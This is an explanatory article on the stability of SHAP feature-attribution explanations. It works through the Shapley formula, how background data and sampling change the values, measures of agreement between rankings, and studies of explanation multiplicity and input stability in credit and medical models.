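# How stable are SHAP explanations, and does stability within one task carry over to another?

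## What SHAP computes and what can change its answer

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. It takes the difference between one prediction, such as a patient's estimated risk of a disease, and an average prediction, then divides that difference among the model's inputs, called features. Each feature's share is its SHAP value. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took the rule for dividing from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its players.

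Lenders and hospitals want SHAP values because people can read them as reasons for a decision, and those reasons should last. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant who is told that a low salary was the main reason for a refusal and sets about earning more. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model and the credit score becomes the main reason, so the applicant is acting on an explanation of a model that has been replaced. Other things besides retraining can change a SHAP value, and they are easier to see after doing the calculation once by hand.

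### Sharing out one prediction

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a toy model that predicts a risk score from two yes-or-no features, fever and cough. A patient with both scores 80 and everyone else scores 0. If the four combinations are equally common, the average score is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP divides the 60-point difference from that average between fever and cough.

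If the fever is revealed first, the expected score rises by 20 points to 40, because half of the patients with a fever also cough. Revealing the cough then raises it by another 40, to 80. If the cough is revealed first, the amounts swap. There is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP averages over both and gives each symptom 30 points.

With more features there are more orders, and the general formula is

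$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

$\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, $N$ is the set of all features and $M$ is their number. The sum runs over every group of features $S$ that leaves out $i$, including the empty group. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the bracket on the right is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is also known. The fraction is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, because the earlier features can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the later ones in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways. With two features, both weights equal one half, and the SHAP value of the fever is ½(40 − 20) + ½(80 − 40) = 30.

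The SHAP values always add up to the prediction minus the base value $v(\varnothing)$, the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. Their main argument for the method is a uniqueness theorem, which shows that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley's rule combines local accuracy with two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets nothing. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its share cannot fall. For example, if the toy model also added 10 points for any cough, the same patient would score 90 against an average of 25, and the shares would be 30 for the fever and 35 for the cough. Lundberg and colleagues also showed the original model to 34 people recruited online and asked them to split the 60 points.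 The even split was the most common answer.

The theorem fixes the division only once somebody has chosen $v$, and that choice is where much of the trouble starts.

### Filling in absent features

A trained model needs a value for every feature and usually has no setting for "unknown". The common remedy is to borrow the missing values from background data, a sample of other cases. To compute $v(S)$, keep the patient's own values for the features in $S$, copy the rest from a background row, run the model on this hybrid patient, and average the outputs over all the rows:

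$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{b \in E} f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the patient, $E$ the set of background rows and $\bar S$ the features outside $S$.

The choice of background rows can greatly change a feature's SHAP value. The calculation above used four patients, one of each kind. If we replace them with patients who all have a fever, half of whom cough, the average score becomes 40. Revealing the patient's fever no longer changes anything, because everyone in the background has one, so the fever's SHAP value falls from 30 to 0 and the cough gets 40 points. The model, the patient and the score of 80 haven't changed. Both answers are correct, but the first explains why this patient scores higher than patients in general, and the second explains why this patient scores higher than other people with a fever. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) make the same point about mortality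 risk in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Comparing an older man with other older men answers a different question from comparing him with the whole population.

An analyst can also draw the missing values from the distribution of cases that match the patient on the features in $S$, instead of copying them from any row. Researchers call this the conditional version of SHAP, and the formula above the marginal or interventional version. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two agree only when the features are independent of one another, which real medical or financial features seldom are. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mortality model that does not use body mass index. Body mass index still comes out as important under conditional SHAP, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which influence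 the prediction. Its marginal SHAP value is zero. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is much easier to compute. The "SHAP values" reported in two papers may therefore be different quantities.

### Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP

Even with $v$ settled, the sum has too many terms. Ten features form 1,024 groups and thirty form more than a billion.

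Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for use with any model, evaluates only some of the groups. It turns each one into a row of ones and zeros (present or absent), takes $v(S)$ as the outcome, and fits a weighted linear regression through the rows. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. A group with $s$ members gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

which is largest for groups that are nearly empty or nearly complete. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full group, so the regression has to match those two exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights a regression over all the groups returns the Shapley values themselves. A regression over a random sample of groups returns an estimate.

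With default settings, the number of features determines whether Kernel SHAP has sampling noise. The standard SHAP software package evaluates $2M + 2048$ groups of features per prediction by default, where $M$ is the number of features. As *RelShap* (2026) explains, Kernel SHAP enumerates every group when the budget covers all $2^M - 2$ of them, excluding the empty and full groups. The default budget is therefore enough for 11 features (2,046 groups) but not for 12 (4,094 groups). If one study has eight features and another has fifty, and both use the default settings, only the study with fifty has sampling noise. When groups are sampled, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found for a census-income prediction that nearly all of the error is variance rather than bias, so repeated runs scatter around roughly the right answer and a larger budget narrows the scatter. *shapr* (2025), which describes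 a software package of that name, recommends evaluating each sampled group together with its complement, an improvement that takes little computation.

A software update alone can also change a SHAP ranking. Since version 0.47.0, the Kernel SHAP routine in the SHAP package has selected the top ten features for each explanation by default. Earlier versions used a different default selection rule.

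TreeSHAP avoids sampling groups of features by using the structure of decision trees. A tree sends each case through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds the prediction. When the feature at a split is known, the case follows one branch. When it is absent, the basic version of TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that took each. It handles all groups at once by tracking the proportion of groups of each size that reaches each leaf. This cuts computing time from order $TL2^M$ to order $TLD^2$, for $M$ features and $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. Because the method does not sample groups, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) credit it with "zero estimation variability" in *Explainable AI for Trees*.

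That is true for a given set of trees and a given $v$. The SHAP package also offers an interventional TreeSHAP, which averages over background rows, and its developers suggest using 100 to 1,000 random ones. If an analyst draws a different hundred rows, TreeSHAP will compute a different answer, although each answer is exact for the rows used. Some software draws the rows automatically. An R implementation of Kernel SHAP, described on RDocumentation, picks 200 at random if the user doesn't supply a background.

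SHAP values from different models can also be in different units. For classifiers from the tree library XGBoost, the SHAP package uses log-odds by default rather than probabilities, so the sizes of SHAP values may not be comparable across models.

### The linear case

Linear models need neither algorithm. Suppose $f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_Mx_M$, with marginal filling-in. Adding feature $i$ to any group replaces its background mean $\bar x_i$ with the patient's value $x_i$ and leaves every other term alone, so the output moves by the same amount whichever features came before. The weights in the Shapley formula sum to one, and the result is

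$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar x_i)$$

A SHAP value in a linear model is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its background mean. Lundberg and Lee state this as a corollary. (They print the base value as $b$, but it should be the average prediction, $b + \sum_i w_i \bar x_i$. The two coincide when every feature has mean zero.)

Suppose a model adds half a point of risk for each unit of systolic blood pressure, and a patient has a reading of 150. SHAP attributes +10 points to blood pressure if the background data have a mean of 130, but −5 points if the background is the patients of a hypertension clinic, with a mean of 160. The sign changes even though the model and the patient are the same.

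### From one patient to a ranking

Everything so far concerns local explanations, which are the SHAP values for one prediction. To rank features for a model as a whole, analysts usually average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases. This average is called the feature's global importance.

In the toy model, the fever feature has SHAP values of +30 for the patient with both symptoms, +10 for the one with only a fever, −30 for the one with only a cough and −10 for the one with neither. These values average to zero, so analysts average the absolute values instead, which gives 20. That average hides a difference between patients, since the absolute value is 30 for those with a cough and 10 for those without. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found the same pattern in a mortality model built on 14,407 people and 79 features, where some out-of-range medical test results had little global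 importance but a very large effect for the few people who had them.

For a linear model, the global importance of feature $i$ is $|w_i|$ times the feature's average distance from its mean, as long as the background and the explained cases come from the same group. A feature with a large coefficient will still rank low if it hardly varies among those cases. The same model can therefore rank features differently for different groups of people. A stable global ranking is also weaker evidence than it may look, because errors in the local explanations of different patients can partly cancel in the average.

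### Five things that can vary

The linear formula $w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$ has only a few parts, so it is a convenient way to organize what can change an explanation. The table names each kind of change and shows where it enters the formula.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Name | Where it enters the linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer randomness: the seed or the draw of background rows | Model and case | Run-to-run stability | $\bar x_i$, through the rows drawn |
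| The input: slight alterations to the data being explained | Model | Input stability | $x_i$ |
| The training sample | Population and task | Resampling stability | $w_i$, through estimation error |
| The population or dataset | Task | Cross-cohort stability | $w_i$, $\bar x_i$ and the spread of the feature |
| The task: the outcome the model predicts | Ideally the cases and features | Cross-task stability | $w_i$, because it now describes another outcome |

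Explainer randomness is the mildest of the five, and some methods have none. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, includes repeated runs in its catalogue of explanation tests but notes that only nondeterministic methods need them.

The training sample can affect a SHAP explanation more than its row in the table suggests. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many models often predict about equally well while relying on different features. If two features carry nearly the same information, a small change in the training data can shift the model's reliance from one to the other, which may change the explanation completely while barely affecting accuracy.

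Changing the task is a different kind of change. A feature's coefficient for predicting who has a disease may differ for good reasons from its coefficient for predicting who will get worse, so disagreement between the two explanations is not necessarily an error.

Researchers have no agreed terms for the different kinds of stability. Meyer and colleagues complain about this in a footnote and use "robustness" when the model is fixed and "stability" when the model changes. Most of the definitions that *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) collects under "stability" concern small changes to the input, with the model fixed. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review, notes that authors often use the two words interchangeably, and then describes a "stability" measure that compares rankings across cross-validation folds, each of which has its own model. *RoSHAP*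 (2026) uses both "robust" and "stable" for results that hold up under bootstrapping (redrawing the data at random with replacement). *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability rate" for yet another property, the share of small perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged.

From here on, explanation stability means how similar explanations remain when one stated thing changes. The names in the table identify that thing. What an author changed and held fixed matters more than whether the author wrote "robust" or "stable".

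### Measuring agreement

Each of these comparisons needs a number for how alike two explanations are. Suppose a clinic explains one patient's risk before and after retraining its model, and ranks the features by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign:

| Feature | SHAP value before | Rank before | SHAP value after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +12 | 1 | +9 | 2 |
| Blood pressure | +8 | 2 | −11 | 1 |
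| Smoking | +6 | 3 | +3 | 4 |
| Cholesterol | −4 | 4 | −5 | 3 |
| Body mass index | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Spearman correlation compares each feature's two ranks. When there are no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (p(p^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and $p$ is the number of features. Four features have each moved by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

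Kendall's tau compares pairs of features. Of the ten pairs here, eight are in the same order in both rankings and two are reversed (age and blood pressure, and smoking and cholesterol). Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both coefficients run from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, and both average zero for random rankings.

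Top-k Jaccard overlap is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists divided by the number that appear in either, regardless of order. For example, if the top three features are age, blood pressure and smoking before retraining, and blood pressure, age and cholesterol afterwards, the lists share two of four distinct features, so the overlap is 0.5.

Sign agreement also takes direction into account. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the number of features that appear in both top-k lists with the same sign, divided by k. Only age meets both conditions here, so sign agreement is 1/3.

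Different measures gave the same pair of explanations scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.33. A reader who saw only the Spearman correlation would think the explanation had changed little after retraining, and would miss that blood pressure, now the most important feature, has switched from raising the patient's risk to lowering it. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 counted different top features as a disagreement between explanations, and 19 counted a change of direction. One described two explanations of a loan denial in which bankruptcy pushed the prediction in opposite directions.

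Top-k lists can also overlap by chance. If two lists of k features are drawn at random from p, each feature on one list has a k/p chance of being on the other, so the lists share k²/p features on average. Two random top-10 lists share an average of 0.1 features if there are 1,000 to choose from, but five if there are only 20. In the clinic's example, k is 3 and p is 5, so random lists would share 1.8 features on average. The actual lists share two, which is barely more than expected by chance.

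Kuncheva's index corrects for this. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) gives it as $(rp - k^2)/(k(p-k))$, where $r$ is the number of shared features. The index is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical lists, and the clinic's lists score 0.17. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) calls Kuncheva's index and Jaccard overlap the most widely accepted measures for top-k lists. The two can give very different impressions of the same result. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared a range of measures on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features and found that omitting the correction for chance greatly changed which pairs looked stable.

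The problem is worst when a dataset has few features, as is often the case in medicine and credit. Krishna and colleagues compared top-5 lists on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants. Two random lists of five out of seven features share 25/7, or about 3.6, features on average, so 70% agreement between two such explanations is about what chance would produce.

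## Repeating SHAP on the same model and the same decision

Running SHAP twice on the same model and the same loan refusal can give a lender different reasons for the refusal. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, call this explanation multiplicity and measure how often it happens. The runs differ only in the software's random choices of which groups of features to evaluate and which background rows to use to fill in missing values. Each choice adds its own sampling error.

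### The error from sampling coalitions

Researchers call a group of features a coalition. When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, Kernel SHAP starts with those that carry the most weight, which have a single feature present or a single feature absent. It then moves on to those with two present or absent, and so on, before drawing at random from the rest. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, give the example of a model with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions. Kernel SHAP evaluates all 30 coalitions with one feature present or absent and all 210 with two, then draws the other 960 at random from about 32,500. Most of those 960 will be different in a second run. On a dataset of dry beans with 16 features, three runs with identical settings ranked different features in the top four for the same bean.

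Their remedy, ST-SHAP, evaluates all coalitions of one size before it starts the next, so only the last, incomplete size involves randomness. If the budget runs out exactly at the end of a size, nothing is random. On the Boston housing data, with 13 features, budgets of 26, 182 and 754 coalitions produced the same top features in all 20 runs.

Repeatable values can still be wrong. Kelodjou and colleagues also compared exact SHAP values with those from the smallest budget that gives repeatable results, which uses only coalitions with just one feature present or just one absent. For a random forest on the Boston data, the two agreed closely, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.91. For a random forest that predicts credit-card default, tau was 0.64 and the average R² was 0.02, so the approximate values predicted the exact ones barely better than giving every feature an equal share would.

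### The error from sampling background rows

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that a marginal SHAP value is an average. Take one background row, compute the feature's SHAP value against that row alone, repeat for every row, and the mean of the results is the usual SHAP value. The textbook formula for the standard error of a mean therefore applies:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

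where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the one-row SHAP values and $N$ is the number of background rows.

In a linear model, the SHAP value against a single row $b$ is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, so $s_i$ is the size of the coefficient times the standard deviation of the feature. With a coefficient of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and 100 background rows, the standard error is 2 × 1/√100 = 0.2. A case one standard deviation above the mean has a true SHAP value of 2, and about 95% of runs will give a value between 1.6 and 2.4. For a case a tenth of a standard deviation above the mean, the true value is 0.2, and about one run in six will give the wrong sign.

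Global importance barely changes. All the cases share the same background, so if the feature's background mean is 0.1 too high, every SHAP value for this feature drops by 0.2. The absolute value shrinks for cases above the mean and grows for cases below it, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the feature has a normal distribution, its global importance rises by only half a percent, from 1.596 to 1.604. An analyst who checks only global importance will conclude that 100 background rows are enough, although every individual explanation is off by 0.2.

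Errors of this size matter most when two features have similar SHAP values. If the true values for an applicant are 1.0 and 0.8, each estimated with an independent standard error of 0.2, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.28. The weaker feature will then rank higher in about 24% of runs, and two runs will disagree about the order 36% of the time. Using 1,600 rows, sixteen times as many, cuts each standard error to a quarter, or 0.05, and two runs then disagree less than once in 200 tries.

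Real models can have much larger errors than this. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. With 100 background rows, the SHAP value for the hour of the day was −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the whole test set as background, the interval was 0 to 5.1. The wider interval implies that the one-row SHAP values have a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. They vary because the same hour raises the prediction relative to some rows and lowers it relative to others. Merrick and Taly also note that the official Kernel SHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 rows.

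If the analyst also draws a new random order of features with each background row, the spread of the results includes both the error from sampling coalitions and the error from sampling the background.

### Early evidence on background size

The SHAP documentation suggested that 100 random rows were enough for the background data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, using a neural network that predicted death in hospital and data from 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They drew 100 backgrounds at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 rows, and recomputed the SHAP values of 13,476 admissions with each background. When the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, the variance of the SHAP values for age fell from 153 to 11, a little more than the tenfold drop that the formula predicts.

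They also divided global rankings into quarters. Two rankings mostly put the same features in the same quarter, and the average Jaccard overlap rose from 0.87 with 100 rows to 0.92 with 1,000. The order within the quarters varied much more. They measured it with a score from machine translation that checks whether neighbouring features stay next to each other in the same order and equals 1 for identical rankings. This score rose from 0.43 to only 0.64. So global rankings can change when the model is not linear and several features have similar importance.

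The middle quarters were the least stable, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that SHAP is better at ranking the most and least important features than those in between. The measure may explain part of this pattern, because a feature can leave the top quarter only by moving down but can leave a middle quarter in either direction. They advised using as many background rows as the budget allows, bearing in mind that computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows. They tested one network on one dataset.

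### Five explanations of each decision

Hwang and colleagues used four datasets. ACS Income covers 45,960 people from Virginia, with eight features each, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Give Me Some Credit covers 45,000 borrowers, with ten features each, and the task is to predict serious delinquency within two years. German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features) and Diabetes (392 women, eight features) are much smaller. The models were a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks, one of them FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data.

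They held back a fifth of each dataset and explained every case in it five times, drawing the 100 background rows with a different random seed each time. This gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each case. They found similar patterns with Kernel SHAP and with Permutation SHAP, which averages over random orders of the features. Three of the datasets have ten features or fewer, so the Kernel SHAP budget covered every coalition, and any disagreement between Kernel SHAP runs comes from the background rows alone. On German Credit the budget covered only 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions, so the disagreement combines error from the background rows with error from sampling coalitions.

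They also compared four ways of choosing the background:

- Random sampling takes 100 training rows at random.
- K-Means groups the training data into 100 clusters and uses their centres.
- PredStrat takes 20 rows from each fifth of the predicted risks.
- Compress Then Explain (CTE) searches for a small set of rows whose averages match those of the full data for a wide family of smooth functions.

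Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) introduced CTE in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*. In their tests on more than 50 datasets, it often matched the accuracy of random sampling with half or a third as many rows.

The table shows how often the single most important feature changed for FT-Transformer under Kernel SHAP.

| Dataset | Background | Cases where the five runs did not all agree | Pairs of runs that disagreed |
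|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Random | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| German Credit | CTE | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | Random | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Diabetes | CTE | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random | 67.7% | 42.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | CTE | 62.0% | 32.0% |

If the lender in Give Me Some Credit reran the explanation five times, two thirds of borrowers would get a different main reason at least once. Two features picked at random from ten would differ 90% of the time, so these explanations are far from random, but that hardly helps a borrower who gets only one. On the two small datasets, the main reason usually stayed the same. Disagreement was greatest for neural networks, so the table shows SHAP near its worst.

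**Euclidean distance can hide disagreement between explanations.** This common measure is the square root of the summed squared differences between two explanations' SHAP values. Hwang and colleagues set a threshold based on how far apart two explanations would be if the same total were divided among the features at random. With 100 or more background rows, at most 0.2% of pairs exceeded the threshold in any setting they tested. Yet on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with FT-Transformer and random backgrounds, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs, which they call an "illusion of stability".

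The contrast is real, but the thresholds exaggerate it. For Give Me Some Credit, the study's formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125 on the probability scale. Only 6.7% of these borrowers became delinquent, so most predictions, and the SHAP values that divide them up, are probably too small to differ by that much. For top-three lists, the threshold is so low that a single changed feature exceeds it. The study's model of random rankings was also tuned to resemble the observed variability, so a result close to that baseline does not mean that an explanation is no better than chance. The raw frequencies are easier to interpret. On German Credit, averaged over the four background methods, the top two features differed in 14% of pairs and the top five in 46%, so on that dataset a longer list of reasons was less likely to stay the same in a second run.

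Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with new seeds while keeping the explainer fixed. On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, but on the two large datasets it generally caused less. A plausible reason is that retrained models vary less when there is more training data, while a background sample of 100 rows is equally rough for a dataset of any size. The results can't establish this, because the four datasets differ in much more than size.

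**Whether stable explanations are also accurate.** For Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues computed a reference explanation with the entire training set as background. K-Means gave the most consistent explanations from run to run, but in many settings they were further from the reference than those from other methods. In a linear model this would hardly happen, because only the background mean matters and Kernel SHAP weights each cluster centre by the size of its cluster. But suppose that a model adds risk only for very high blood pressure. Averaging patients into clusters removes some of the extreme readings, and the average prediction changes with them. K-Means then gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. (For the neural networks this comparison is less clean, because some of the sampled and reference results came from separate runs whose predictions did not match.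 The largest gap was 0.22 in predicted probability.)

CTE was about as variable from run to run as random sampling. It helped on Give Me Some Credit but not on the two small datasets in the table. This is compatible with Baniecki and colleagues' results, because they measured errors in the SHAP values, and a smaller error may still be large enough to reorder two almost equal features.

**Explanations can be unstable even for confident predictions.** Hwang and colleagues compared predictions of at least 90% or at most 10% with those between 40% and 60%, and the top three features changed in both groups when SHAP was repeated. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several kinds of model had feature rankings at least as unstable for confident predictions as for borderline ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the features may have similar SHAP values in these cases. For example, a predicted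 risk of 4% counts as confident, but if the average is 7%, SHAP has only three percentage points to divide among ten features.

Confidence did not help one German Credit applicant whom FT-Transformer rated a bad risk with a probability of 94%. These are the results of five Kernel SHAP runs:

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
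| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

No two runs had the same top three, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant is an extreme case, however. The median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs. A table like this takes five runs instead of one, and it would show a loan officer whether an applicant's top features are stable.

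### Sampling until the ranking holds

An analyst can keep sampling until the ranking is reliable enough, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents an algorithm for this, StableSHAP. The analyst chooses how many top features to rank and an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.

StableSHAP starts with 100 samples per feature. Each sample puts the features in a random order and records how much the prediction changes when the feature in question is added to those before it. The algorithm ranks the features by the size of their average change, then tests whether the first feature truly ranks above all the others, whether the second truly ranks above all those below it, and so on down to the last rank the analyst wants. The test accounts for the possibility that a feature came first by chance.

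When the test cannot separate features $i$ and $j$, StableSHAP estimates how many samples each would need:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)}{g^2}$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the two estimates, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of single samples, and $z$ is a cutoff from the normal distribution that depends on α (1.645 for an error rate of 10%). The algorithm discards the old samples for these two features, draws new ones and tests again. A variant gives more samples to the noisier feature. If both standard deviations are 2, a gap of 0.2 requires 541 samples per feature and a gap of 0.1 requires about 2,165. A gap of 0.04 requires about 13,500, more than the 10,000 that Goldwasser and Hooker allowed, so StableSHAP may report that it could not verify the ranking.

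In one example from the Adult census data, marital status ranked first by such a clear margin that it required only the first 100 samples. Most of the additional samples went to features with high but uncertain ranks. When Goldwasser and Hooker used ordinary sampling on these data, with the same total number of samples spread evenly over the features, they found more ranking errors in every setting, and the error rate often exceeded α.

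Goldwasser and Hooker tested StableSHAP on five datasets, with 30 predictions per setting and 50 runs of each prediction. The highest error rate they found was 10% when the target was 10%, and 20% when the target was 20%. These measurements matter because the theory doesn't fully cover retesting. Each retest uses fresh samples, so it is independent of the last test, but it is also another chance to verify a wrong feature order. The figures leave out the hardest cases, because the experiment kept only predictions for which the algorithm returned a result in at least 90% of runs.

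A more conservative version, SPRT-SHAP, uses Kernel SHAP and a test that stays valid however often the analyst checks the results. Its error rate never exceeded 8%, but at α = 10% it could not reliably rank the top five features on any of the five datasets.

Goldwasser and Hooker also provide a test for explanations that someone has already computed. On German Credit, at an error rate of 5%, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions.

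### What more computation can and cannot remove

With enough computation, both sampling errors disappear. On Diabetes, when Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training rows as background and evaluated every coalition, the share of pairs with different top-three lists rounded to zero. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the background from 100 random rows to 1,600 cut that share from 49% to 19% for FT-Transformer. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks under most background methods, even with all 790 training rows, because the coalitions were still sampled. Evaluating all 65,536 coalitions against all 790 rows would remove the remaining differences, but it would take about 52 million model evaluations per applicant.

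Enumerating every coalition is infeasible for models with many features. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP on a heart-arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, using 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, and the top three features differed in about 80% of pairs of runs. Their software kept only ten features in each explanation, and two runs on the same patient often kept different ones.

When two features are nearly tied, halving the gap between their contributions quadruples the number of samples needed to separate them. If the contributions are equal, as they were for the patient with a fever and a cough, the features have no correct order. Reporting such features as tied is more honest than drawing another million samples.

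Computation also can't determine which background to use. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a rejected loan applicant a default risk of 0.28. When they compared the applicant with all applicants, the SHAP values for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all rounded to 0.00. When they compared the applicant only with accepted applicants, the values were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. Someone has to decide whether to tell the applicant how they differ from everyone who applied or from the people who got a loan.

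## Adding noise to the data being explained

Two blood-pressure readings taken from the same patient a few minutes apart are rarely identical. If the difference hardly changes the model's risk estimate, a doctor would expect it to hardly change the explanation either. Tests of input stability check this by altering a case slightly, keeping the model fixed, and comparing the SHAP values before and after.

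### The local Lipschitz measure

According to *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, the first formal measure of this kind came from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They search the neighbourhood of a case for the point where the explanation changes most in proportion to the change in the data:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

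Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of SHAP values for case $x$, the double bars stand for straight-line distance, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the neighbourhood. The name comes from calculus, where a function is locally Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A low value means a stable explanation.

Suppose a patient has two standardized features, with values 0.50 and 0.20 and SHAP values 0.30 and 0.10. A neighbour with values 0.53 and 0.24 is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 away. If the neighbour's SHAP values are 0.36 and 0.02, the explanation has changed by √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10, and the ratio is 2. Another neighbour, also 0.05 away, has SHAP values of 0.54 and −0.22. The explanation has now changed by 0.40, so the ratio is 8. If no other neighbour has a higher ratio, the measure is 8, however small the other ratios are.

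Because it is impossible to check every point near a case, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimizer that tried 40 points per case. They tested SHAP and LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network changed considerably between some neighbouring points. On images of handwritten digits, noise that barely changed the network's confidence still changed the explanations, sometimes dramatically.

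Their tests on standard tabular datasets are harder to interpret because most of them used random forests, whose predictions jump at thresholds. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk when systolic blood pressure exceeds 140. Between readings of 139.9 and 140.1, the SHAP value changes by 10, so the ratio of that change to the change in blood pressure is 50. Between 139.99 and 140.01, the ratio is 500. The true maximum is infinite, so the estimate depends on how close the optimizer gets to a threshold.

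The value also depends on the units of the model's output. A clinic that reports risk in percentage points instead of as a fraction between 0 and 1 will get a value a hundred times as high for the same model. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) prefer a score between 0 and 1 that they can compare across methods, datasets and models.

### When the prediction changes too

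SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If the background data stay the same, so does the average, and therefore

$$\sum_i \bigl(\phi_i(x') - \phi_i(x)\bigr) = f(x') - f(x)$$

If noise raises a patient's predicted risk by 12 points, the sum of the SHAP values must also rise by 12 points, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. Any test that counts every change as instability therefore penalizes SHAP for correctly reflecting changes in the model's prediction.

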